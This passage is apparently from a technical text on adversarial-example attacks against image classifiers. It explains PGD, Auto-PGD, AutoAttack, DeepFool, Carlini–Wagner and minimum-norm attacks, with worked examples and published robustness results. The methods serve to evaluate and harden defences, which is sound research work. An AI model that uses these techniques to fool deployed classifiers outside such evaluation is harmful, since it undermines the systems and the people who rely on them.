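Checking the label at every step requires no extra forward pass, because the scores have already been computed. It also catches successes that would be missed by checking only the point with the highest loss. A higher loss does not always mean a smaller margin, so that point may be classified correctly even though an earlier point with a lower loss was misclassified. Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, checked every step of every restart and counted an image as robust only if none had succeeded. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that the standard PGD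 implementations in three common libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) do not check for success along the way and always run all $T$ steps. On an undefended ImageNet network, half the images needed at most three steps to be misclassified.

### An example with two pixels

Consider an image with two pixel values and let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to them. Suppose the margin is

$$g(u,v) = 0.06 - 0.4u + 0.1v - 5uv,$$

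with a budget of 0.1 for each value, and that the pixel range imposes no further limit. The attacker wants $g$ below zero. The gradient of $g$ is $(-0.4 - 5v,\ 0.1 - 5u)$, and the attack steps against its sign.

At the original image the gradient is $(-0.4,\ 0.1)$, so FGSM raises $u$ and lowers $v$ by the full budget, reaching $(0.1, -0.1)$. There $g$ is still 0.06, because the linear terms lower the margin by 0.05 and the product term raises it by the same amount.

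PGD with a step of 0.04, started at the original image for simplicity, begins in the same direction but soon turns:

| Step | $(u, v)$ | Margin $g$ | Gradient of $g$ | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.060 | (−0.4, 0.1) | raise $u$, lower $v$ |
| 1 | (0.04, −0.04) | 0.048 | (−0.2, −0.1) | raise both |
| 2 | (0.08, 0) | 0.028 | (−0.4, −0.3) | raise both |
| 3 | (0.10, 0.04) | 0.004 | (−0.6, −0.4) | raise both |
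| 4 | (0.10, 0.08) | −0.012 | | |

After the first step, $u$ is large enough that raising $v$ lowers the margin, so the second step raises $v$. The third step would take $u$ to 0.12, but the projection returns it to 0.10. The label changes at step four. One more step would reach the corner $(0.1, 0.1)$, where $g = -0.02$, the lowest value in the allowed square.

The attack fails from other starting points. From $(-0.08, -0.09)$ the gradient is $(0.05, 0.5)$, so the attack lowers both values and the projection puts it on the corner $(-0.1, -0.1)$, where $g = 0.04$. Every further step leaves the square and is projected back to the same corner. From $(0.05, -0.09)$ the attack moves to $(0.01, -0.05)$, then back, and alternates between these two points forever, with $g = 0.0535$ at both. A step size of 0.02 would escape this loop and reach a wrong label on the eighth step, but no smaller step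 size would free an attack from the corner.

Of all starting points in the square, 18% end in the bad corner and 14% in a loop. A single random start therefore fails with probability 0.32 even though an adversarial example exists. Five independent starts all fail with probability $0.32^5$, or about 0.3%.

### The landscape that Mądry and colleagues found

A real image has thousands of pixel values, so the number of bad corners could be enormous. To see whether they matter, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random points in the allowed set, continuing until the loss stopped rising. They tested both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained on PGD examples.

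Runs from different starting points ended at many different local maxima. The distances between these maxima were close to the distance expected between two random points in the allowed set, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. The loss dipped between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, so they lay on the side that FGSM moves away from. The final loss values for any one image were still tightly clustered, with no outliers, so they hardly depended on the starting point.

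From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They then measured how much attacks using increasing amounts of computation reduced the accuracy of their PGD-trained networks.

| Network and budget | Attack | Gradient steps per image | Accuracy |
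|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | none | 0 | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | none | 0 | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, other settings did not lower the accuracy much further. On MNIST, accuracy was still falling at 2,000 gradient steps, so restarts were still useful even though they reached similar loss values. An image may be so close to the threshold between a right and a wrong label that a small difference in loss determines whether the classifier gets it right.

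How much a one-step attack can overstate a network's robustness depends on how the network was trained. A CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples was 95.1% accurate under FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered images, but 0.0% accurate under seven steps of PGD.

The landscape study does not rule out better attacks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist. Random restarts can miss a maximum that few starting points lead to. If one start in 100,000 leads to it, there is about a 37% chance that 100,000 random starts will all miss it. The conjecture also covers only attackers who follow gradients, so it gives no assurance against other kinds of search.

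A smooth loss curve that levels off does not show that a network is robust either. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained two small networks on PGD examples from Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1, the networks had similar average loss curves, with final values that differed by 0.05. Their robust accuracies at that budget were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%, but at a budget of 0.2 they were 8.35% and 68.24%. The progress of an attack at one budget is therefore a poor guide to a network's robustness at another.

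### Choosing the settings

The step size $\alpha$ and the number of steps $T$ depend on each other. A pixel value may have to cross its whole allowed interval, which is $2\varepsilon$ wide, so a run can reach every point from every start only if $T\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon$. The 40-step MNIST attack of Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01, so it could move a value by at most 0.4, less than the necessary 0.6. Their CIFAR-10 attack used steps of 2/255. Seven of these can move a value by at most 14/255, less than the necessary 16/255, but twenty are more than enough.

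Steps that are too large instead make the attack loop, as in the two-pixel example. Loops are also common with real images. With a fixed step size, an attack that keeps hitting the edges of the allowed set can only reach a discrete set of points, so it eventually returns to one it has already visited. PGD is deterministic after its random start, so from there it repeats the same steps. *Stop Walking in Circles!* uses this to end a run as soon as it cycles, which often cut the number of iterations by a factor of 10 on several ImageNet networks. A fixed step limit is wasteful for most images and too low for a few, since some need thousands of iterations before the label changes.

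No single fixed step size is best for every network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with steps of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$ on 43 networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A step of $\varepsilon/4$ with momentum, which carries over part of the previous move, was most often the best choice. Carmon and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each budget.

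*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends checking that a run is long enough by plotting the success rate against the number of iterations and continuing until it levels off. A quicker check is to double the number of iterations and see whether the result improves. According to the paper, attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and steps of 1/255 should converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations. Passing this test means only that more steps of the same kind will not help, and a run stuck in the bad corner of the two-pixel example would also pass.

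Restarts can strengthen an attack even when more steps do not. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, report a robust accuracy of 57.4% for a CIFAR-10 network, which fell only to 57.2% when they increased the number of steps to 100. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on a subset of 1,000 test images and got 52.9%. Because the subset was small, chance could account for up to about three points of the difference, but probably not all of it. This attack required up to 100,000 forward and backward passes per image.

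A better loss function is often a cheaper remedy. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x Z_y + \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\, \nabla_x Z_j .$$

If the network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is almost 1 and every other probability is almost 0, so all the terms are tiny. The sign step ignores magnitude, but the computer rounds very small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero is zero. Suppose the three highest scores are 10, 8 and 5. The correct class has a probability of about 88% and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no label, but the runner-up's probability becomes about $e^{-200}$, which is too small for the usual 32-bit numbers, so the attack stops moving. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

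The margin avoids the problem. Carlini and Wagner's loss is $-m(x)$, and its gradient, $\nabla_x Z_j - \nabla_x Z_y$ for the highest wrong class $j$, does not shrink as confidence grows. It does still change with the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another difference of scores, which gives the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{Z_y - \max_{j\neq y} Z_j}{Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_3}},$$

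where $Z_{\pi_1}$ and $Z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals $-2/5 = -0.4$ before and after the multiplication by 100. Across the 43 networks, the most consistent fixed-step attack left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin and 50.47% with DLR. Margin and DLR were equal on average, but on individual networks the margin could be up to 21 points worse than DLR and was never more than 5 points better.

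An attacker can also target each wrong class in turn. An untargeted attack pursues whichever class looks most promising at each step and may never try the one that would have worked. Croce and Hein compared untargeted DLR attacks with five restarts against targeted ones aimed at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attacks gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. The gain was usually a few percentage points, but it exceeded 11 for three networks. Not all of the gain comes from the targets, because the targeted attacks used nine runs and the untargeted ones used five. On MNIST, the untargeted attacks were mostly better.

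### Auto-PGD

Since the right step size varies by network, Croce and Hein designed a version of PGD that adjusts it during the run. The user of Auto-PGD sets only the number of iterations. The first step has size $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the whole allowed set. Later updates use momentum: with $z^{(t+1)}$ as the result of an ordinary projected step, the next point is the projection of

$$x^{(t)} + 0.75\,\bigl(z^{(t+1)} - x^{(t)}\bigr) + 0.25\,\bigl(x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)}\bigr).$$

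At fixed checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not changed there. After halving, the run resumes from the best point so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps, so the run starts with a long search using large steps and then makes increasingly fine adjustments. A rule like this would break the loop in the two-pixel example, because no step in the loop lowers the margin and half the step size is enough to escape.

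Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with the best of six fixed-step variants on each of the 43 networks. With the same number of iterations and restarts, Auto-PGD won on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin and 35 with DLR. This is a strong result, because choosing the best of six after the fact favours the fixed-step attacks. But its average gain over the most consistent variant was only 0.8 points with cross-entropy and 1.9 with DLR. Most of the networks on which Auto-PGD lost had gradients that misled any attack that followed them. Large fixed steps of $2\varepsilon$ worked better on these networks, probably because they amount to a random search.

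### AutoAttack and the published defences

Croce and Hein then combined four attacks into one test, AutoAttack, with fixed settings for every network. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with a targeted form of DLR. The third is FAB, a minimum-norm attack. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that improve its objective, so it needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

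FAB needs two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, according to Croce and Hein's earlier *Minimally Distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). An image that survives everything therefore costs about this much:

| Part of AutoAttack | Runs × iterations | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 × 100 | 100 | 100 |
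| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 × 100 | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 × 100 | about 1,800 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 × 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | about 7,800 | 1,900 |

The number of backward passes is slightly below the 2,000 that Mądry and colleagues used in their most expensive MNIST attack.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic networks from recent papers on defences and found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported for 48 of them. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8 of those. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Its developers had used 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 gradient steps per image. Croce and Hein also tested six networks that add randomness to their computations. For three of them, they averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD, which takes 20 times as much computation.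 Randomness had little influence on the other three, so they attacked these without averaging, at two budgets each. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

The results for the separate attacks show why one is not enough. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent, and the CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 or almost the same:

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
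|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues), MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Replacement for the softmax loss, CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
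| *k*-winners-take-all activation, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

An evaluator using only cross-entropy would have reported 89% robust accuracy for the fourth network, when the true figure is zero. Targeted DLR was the most dependable single attack. Its result was never more than 12 points above that of the best attack on the same network, while the gap reached 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy.

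The MNIST row bears on the conjecture of a universal first-order adversary. Square Attack, which never computes a gradient, found more adversarial examples on the network of Mądry and colleagues than either version of Auto-PGD, and it was the strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks. The conjecture covers only gradient attacks, so this result does not contradict it, but it does show that a network that resists PGD may not resist other attacks. The CIFAR-10 results fit the conjecture better, since AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of PGD training by only three points.

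Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. The *k*-winners-take-all network is discontinuous, so its gradients are of little use, and AutoAttack's result depends almost entirely on Square Attack. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and 10 restarts, robust accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

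Papers now commonly report accuracy under a series of attacks ending with AutoAttack. For a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, *CARD* (2026) reports 82.5% accuracy on unaltered images, 57.5% under FGSM, 51.5% under 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, 50.6% with the margin loss and 48.0% under AutoAttack. Accuracy is 3.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD with cross-entropy, but AutoAttack takes roughly a hundred times as many backward passes.

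Researchers sometimes shorten the evaluation to save compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an evaluation on a quarter of the CIFAR test images, with 40 steps instead of 100 and without FAB. The paper's reasons are that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early and that FAB added little on these networks. Comparisons between the networks remain reasonable because the settings were the same for all of them. But using only 2,500 images leaves a sampling error of about one percentage point, and omitting steps or attacks can raise the reported robust accuracy but not lower it, so such figures should not appear beside full AutoAttack results.

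### Refinements since AutoAttack

Recent work has looked for single attacks that come close to AutoAttack at a small part of its cost. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, define the margin in terms of probabilities, $p_{\max} - p_y$, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability of a wrong class. Its gradient is

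$$p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla_x \log p_{\max}.$$

The first part pushes the image away from the correct class, and the second pulls it towards the leading wrong one. The ordinary margin loss adds the same two gradients with equal weights. If the weights are probabilities instead, the attack concentrates on the leading wrong class only once that class has a substantial probability.

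Xie and colleagues tested this loss on 29 of the highest-ranked networks in RobustBench. On the top CIFAR-10 network, switching the loss from cross-entropy to the probability margin lowered accuracy under ordinary PGD from 73.98% to 71.76%. Keeping cross-entropy and switching from PGD to Auto-PGD lowered it only to 73.84%. The other networks followed the same pattern, so for networks like these, the choice of loss matters much more than the step-size rule.

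The full method, the Probability Margin Attack, uses 100 steps. It follows only one of the two probabilities for the first 25 steps, then their difference. It took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time and came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's result on every network. With targeted Auto-PGD added, it took a quarter of AutoAttack's time and gave slightly lower robust accuracies on all 29 networks. Like cross-entropy, the new loss has the weakness that its gradient vanishes when $p_y$ is close to 1. Highly ranked networks have already been tested with AutoAttack, but an unfamiliar defence with very large scores could defeat the faster method.

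Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, kept the existing losses but changed their order, starting the attack with cross-entropy and then switching to DLR. A further variant spends a few early steps moving away from an unpromising class, the one with the tenth-highest score. On a CIFAR-10 network, untargeted Auto-PGD with DLR gave a robust accuracy of 68.23% in 276 seconds, and the improved variant gave 67.44% in 275 seconds. Nine targeted runs gave 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds. Starting with DLR and then switching to cross-entropy was less effective, leaving robust accuracy at 69.55%. The variant came similarly close to the targeted attack on the other datasets, so one untargeted run can achieve most of what nine targeted runs do.

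Xie and colleagues also ran 17 attacks one after another on the ten CIFAR-10 networks. For nine of them, robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure. For the tenth, which combines several classifiers, it was 0.99 points below, enough to move that network from third place to fifth. A difference of less than a point between two AutoAttack scores may therefore reflect how well the attacks suit each network rather than which network is more robust.

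## Finding the smallest perturbation

PGD with a fixed budget treats all perturbations in the allowed set alike, however large they are, and its sign steps push many pixel values to the edge of the set. The perturbation it returns is within the budget but rarely the smallest that works. In the two-pixel example, the margin was

$$g(u,v) = 0.06 - 0.4u + 0.1v - 5uv,$$

and PGD with a budget of 0.1 reached a wrong label at $(0.10, 0.08)$. A smaller change would have been enough. The margin is linear in $u$ when $v$ is fixed, and linear in $v$ when $u$ is fixed, so its lowest value over the square $|u|, |v| \le t$ lies at a corner. As the square grows, the corner $(t,t)$ is the first to reach a margin of zero, when

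$$5t^2 + 0.3t - 0.06 = 0.$$

The exact $\ell_\infty$ minimum is therefore 0.0836. A nonlinear network with thousands of pixel values as input has no such formula, so the attacker has to search.

### Bisection on the budget

The simplest search runs PGD repeatedly with different budgets. It starts with a budget at which PGD fails and a larger one at which it succeeds, then tries the midpoint. The midpoint replaces the smaller budget if PGD fails there, or the larger one if it succeeds, and the search repeats with the new pair.

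In the example, the bracket starts as 0.05 to 0.10. PGD fails at 0.075, where the lowest margin in the square is 0.0094, and succeeds at 0.0875. It then fails at 0.08125 and succeeds at 0.084375. After these four runs, the bracket is one-sixteenth of its original width. The attacker reports the upper end, 0.084375, because PGD found an adversarial example at that budget but not at the lower end. The reported value is 1% above the true minimum.

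A failed run may only mean that PGD got stuck. Suppose the run at 0.0875 starts from a random point that leads it to the bad corner, where both values are negative. Bisection then discards everything below 0.0875, although the minimum lies there, and no later run can correct the mistake. Restarts matter more in bisection than in a single evaluation because one false failure affects all the runs after it.

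*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024), a comparison of gradient attacks, uses a version of the search that needs no bracket in advance. For $\ell_\infty$, it starts with a budget of 1/255 and doubles it after each failure, or halves it after each success, until it has both a failure and a success. It then bisects between the last two budgets. With ten runs in total, an image whose minimum is 5/255 takes four runs to bracket (failures at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, success at 8/255), and the other six narrow the bracket to a sixteenth of 1/255. The ten runs share a limit of 2,000 passes, counting forward and backward passes separately, which leaves about 100 gradient steps for each run.

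### DeepFool

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the smallest perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied this formula to the tangent of the network, moved to the point it gave, and repeated the calculation there until the label changed. For a classifier with two labels and score $s$, the $\ell_2$ step from the current point is

$$r = -\frac{s(x)}{\|\nabla s(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla s(x).$$

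With more classes, the attack computes the distance to the tangent boundary of every wrong class and steps towards the nearest. This requires a gradient for each class, so one step on a ten-class network takes ten backward passes. The steps tend to end almost exactly on the boundary, so the attack multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

The $\ell_\infty$ version moves every pixel value by the same amount, the margin divided by the sum of the absolute gradient entries. In the two-pixel example the first estimate is $0.06/0.5 = 0.12$, and the signs of the gradient lead to $(0.12, -0.12)$. The tangent has a margin of zero there, but the true margin is 0.072, higher than at the original image, because the tangent leaves out the product term. This is the wrong corner. Along the diagonal through it the margin never falls below 0.0475, so a longer first step would not help either.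 The attack has to compute a new gradient:

| Step | $(u, v)$ | Margin $g$ | Sum of absolute gradient entries | Size of next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.060 | 0.50 | 0.120 |
| 1 | (0.120, −0.120) | 0.072 | 0.70 | 0.103 |
| 2 | (0.017, −0.017) | 0.053 | 0.33 | 0.161 |
| 3 | (0.178, −0.178) | 0.130 | 1.28 | 0.101 |
| 4 | (0.077, −0.077) | 0.051 | 0.30 | 0.170 |
| 5 | (0.247, 0.093) | −0.145 | | |

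The label changes at step five, but the perturbation has size 0.247, almost three times the minimum. Each step is the shortest path from the current point to the tangent boundary, but their sum need not be the shortest path from the original image. Scaling the perturbation down until the label is about to revert reduces its size to 0.107. DeepFool does better on this example with $\ell_2$ steps, changing the label after two steps with a perturbation of length 0.155, where the true minimum is 0.112.

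Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) examines why it can fail to do so. Under $\ell_2$, the direction of the perturbation provides a check. At the closest point of a smooth boundary, the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, and so parallel to the gradient of the margin, as long as no pixel value is at its limit. In the example, the perturbation and the gradient differ in direction by almost 60° at DeepFool's endpoint.

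DeepFool worked better on real networks than in this example, usually needing fewer than three iterations. On a small CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 3.0% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, compared with 3.9% for the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues and 13% for FGSM. DeepFool took 0.22 seconds per image, and L-BFGS took more than 7. The comparison with FGSM is less informative, because FGSM used one budget for the whole test set, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, and most images needed a smaller one. FGSM is also an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and in that norm its perturbations were two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

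An imprecise attack can also give a misleading measure of how well a defence works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples, then measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM exaggerated the gain in robustness and missed a drop that DeepFool detected after the first pass through the data.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the weighted sum of Szegedy and colleagues and tested what to put into it. For a target class $t$, their $\ell_2$ attack minimises

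$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Bigl(\max_{j\neq t} Z_j(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Bigr).$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty $f$ is positive while another class has the highest score and zero once the target has it. While $f$ is zero, only the size term contributes to the objective. With a positive $\kappa$, the attack searches for a perturbation that makes the target's score exceed every other class's score by at least $\kappa$.

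The constant $c$ sets the weight of the penalty for a correct label relative to the size of the perturbation. In the two-pixel example, let $\max(g, 0)$ be the penalty. With $c = 0.2$ the sum is lowest at $(0.047, 0.013)$, where the label is still correct, because going further would increase the size term by more than it reduces the weighted penalty. With $c = 0.3$ the lowest point is $(0.097, 0.055)$, which is the exact $\ell_2$ minimum. In theory, the lowest point stays there for any $c$ above about 0.287, but with a larger constant gradient descent follows the steepest slope of the penalty more closely and may cross the boundary somewhere else. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that attacks with $c$ below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while those with $c$ above 1 always did but returned larger perturbations. The attack therefore uses a binary search for the smallest constant that works. In their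 tests of different penalties, they used 20 values of $c$ for each image and, for each value, 10,000 iterations of Adam, a variant of gradient descent with adaptive steps.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties, and the average perturbation differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had mostly used, did worst. With penalties based on the softmax probabilities, no single weighting constant suits the whole search. For one of them, the average gradient was $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to move the search away from the original image is then far too large near the boundary.

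Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step interferes with optimisers such as Adam, which carry information from one step to the next and do not take account of the clipping. Clipping inside the objective creates flat regions, where a pixel value beyond the limit has a derivative of zero and cannot return. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\tanh(w_i) + 1\bigr)$$

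and optimised $w$, which may take any value. The right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, so every $w$ gives a valid image. With the best penalties, however, this change of variables made little difference to the size of the perturbations.

Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attack must round its result, and rounding can undo a perturbation this small. When that happened, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel value at a time until the classifier mislabeled the image again. They counted only attacks that still worked after rounding.

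The attack replaces the size term for $\ell_\infty$ because that term depends only on the largest change to any pixel value. Reducing that change lets another grow, and the search oscillates between them. The replacement penalises every change above a threshold $\tau$, and the attack lowers $\tau$ by 10% whenever all changes are below it.

On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target for each image, the $\ell_2$ attack found perturbations with an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet the averages were 0.32 and 0.91. DeepFool had thus overestimated the distance to the boundary by a factor of up to five. Under $\ell_\infty$ the new attack had only a small advantage, and for the easiest CIFAR-10 targets it did worse, averaging 0.0092 compared with 0.0078 for the iterated sign attack of Kurakin and colleagues with a search over budgets. For these two norms, the new attacks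 were mostly 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. Its developers trained one network with a softmax that divides all scores by a temperature $T$, such as 100, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the training images. They then trained a second network with the same architecture on these probabilities, at the same temperature. They set the temperature back to 1 to classify new images. They reported that the defence reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

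The second network learns to produce scores about $T$ times as large, because the softmax divides them by $T$ during training. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of absolute scores averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. Without the division after training, the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy then rounds to zero, as it does for any extremely confident network, and attacks that follow it leave the image unchanged. In an earlier note, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the inputs to the softmax again and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

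The penalty $f$, like the margin loss, avoids this problem. On the distilled networks, Carlini and Wagner reached the target label for every image in all three norms they tested:

| Average $\ell_2$ length, random target | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that defensive distillation adds almost no value. This correctly rebuts the claim that distillation reduces the attack success rate to 0.5%, but distillation did nearly double the smallest perturbation needed on CIFAR-10. Reporting only a 100% success rate, with no limit on perturbation size, would have hidden that increase. Dividing the scores by $T$ should repair any attack that fails because of vanishing gradients. It repaired L-BFGS, but FGSM still failed, for reasons that remained unexplained.

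### Adjusting the radius during the search

Bisection and the search over $c$ both require a full optimisation for each value tested. Later attacks change the allowed perturbation size after each gradient step, so they need only one run.

In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) introduced DDN, an attack that treats the perturbation as a direction multiplied by a length. Each iteration changes the direction with a gradient step, then shortens the perturbation slightly if the classifier's prediction is wrong or lengthens it slightly if the prediction is correct. DDN achieved results comparable to the Carlini–Wagner attack in as few as 100 iterations.

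*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) extends the idea to other norms. Its attack, FMN, is PGD with a radius $\varepsilon$ that changes at every iteration:

1. Compute the margin and its gradient at the current perturbation $\delta$.
2. If the label is wrong, store $\delta$ if it is the smallest success so far, and reduce $\varepsilon$ by a fraction $\gamma$, or to the size of the best success if that is smaller.
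3. If the label is correct but the search has succeeded before, increase $\varepsilon$ by the fraction $\gamma$.
4. If the search has never succeeded, set $\varepsilon$ to the size of $\delta$ plus the estimated distance from there to the boundary, using the same tangent formula as DeepFool.
5. Take a gradient step, project the result onto the new radius and the pixel range, and repeat.

Both $\gamma$ and the length of the gradient step shrink during the run, so the radius swings widely at first and then settles. Here is a simplified run on the two-pixel example, with sign steps of 0.04 and $\gamma$ fixed at 10%:

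| Step | $(u, v)$ | Margin $g$ | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.060 | 0.1200 |
| 1 | (0.04, −0.04) | 0.048 | 0.2000 |
| 2 | (0.08, 0) | 0.028 | 0.1200 |
| 3 | (0.12, 0.04) | −0.008 | 0.1080 |
| 4 | (0.108, 0.08) | −0.018 | 0.0972 |
| 5 | (0.0972, 0.0972) | −0.016 | 0.0875 |
| 6 | (0.0875, 0.0875) | −0.005 | 0.0787 |
| 7 | (0.0787, 0.0787) | 0.005 | 0.0866 |
| 8 | (0.0866, 0.0866) | −0.003 | |

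After eight gradient steps the best perturbation is 0.0866, less than 4% above the minimum, and a shrinking $\gamma$ would bring it closer. In bisection, by contrast, a single failed run uses up its whole step limit. A wrong decision about the radius also does less harm here than in bisection, because the radius can move back at the next step. *HO-FMN* (2024) splits this algorithm into interchangeable parts (loss, optimiser and step-size schedule) that an evaluator can tune for the network under test.

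The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which is also part of AutoAttack, corrects two faults of DeepFool. It projects the current image onto the tangent boundary and the pixel range at once, so each step gives a valid image. It also projects the original image onto the same tangent boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two results, which keeps the search from drifting away from the original as DeepFool did in the example. After finding an adversarial image, FAB moves part of the way back towards the original and continues the search.

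All these attacks are heuristics that cannot solve the problem exactly. The size of the perturbation they return is an upper bound on the minimum, which could be much smaller. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* found that earlier attacks sometimes "drastically overestimate" the minimum. An evaluator who has run several attacks should therefore keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. Its size is still only an upper bound, but it is at least as tight as the bound from any one of those attacks.

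### Robustness–perturbation curves

Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives the robustness–perturbation curve. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest perturbation found for image $x$, counted as zero when the network mislabels the unaltered image, the measured curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{share of test images with } d(x) > \varepsilon.$$

The curve of accuracy against perturbation size starts at the accuracy on unperturbed images and never rises. Each $d(x)$, the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found for image $x$, is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

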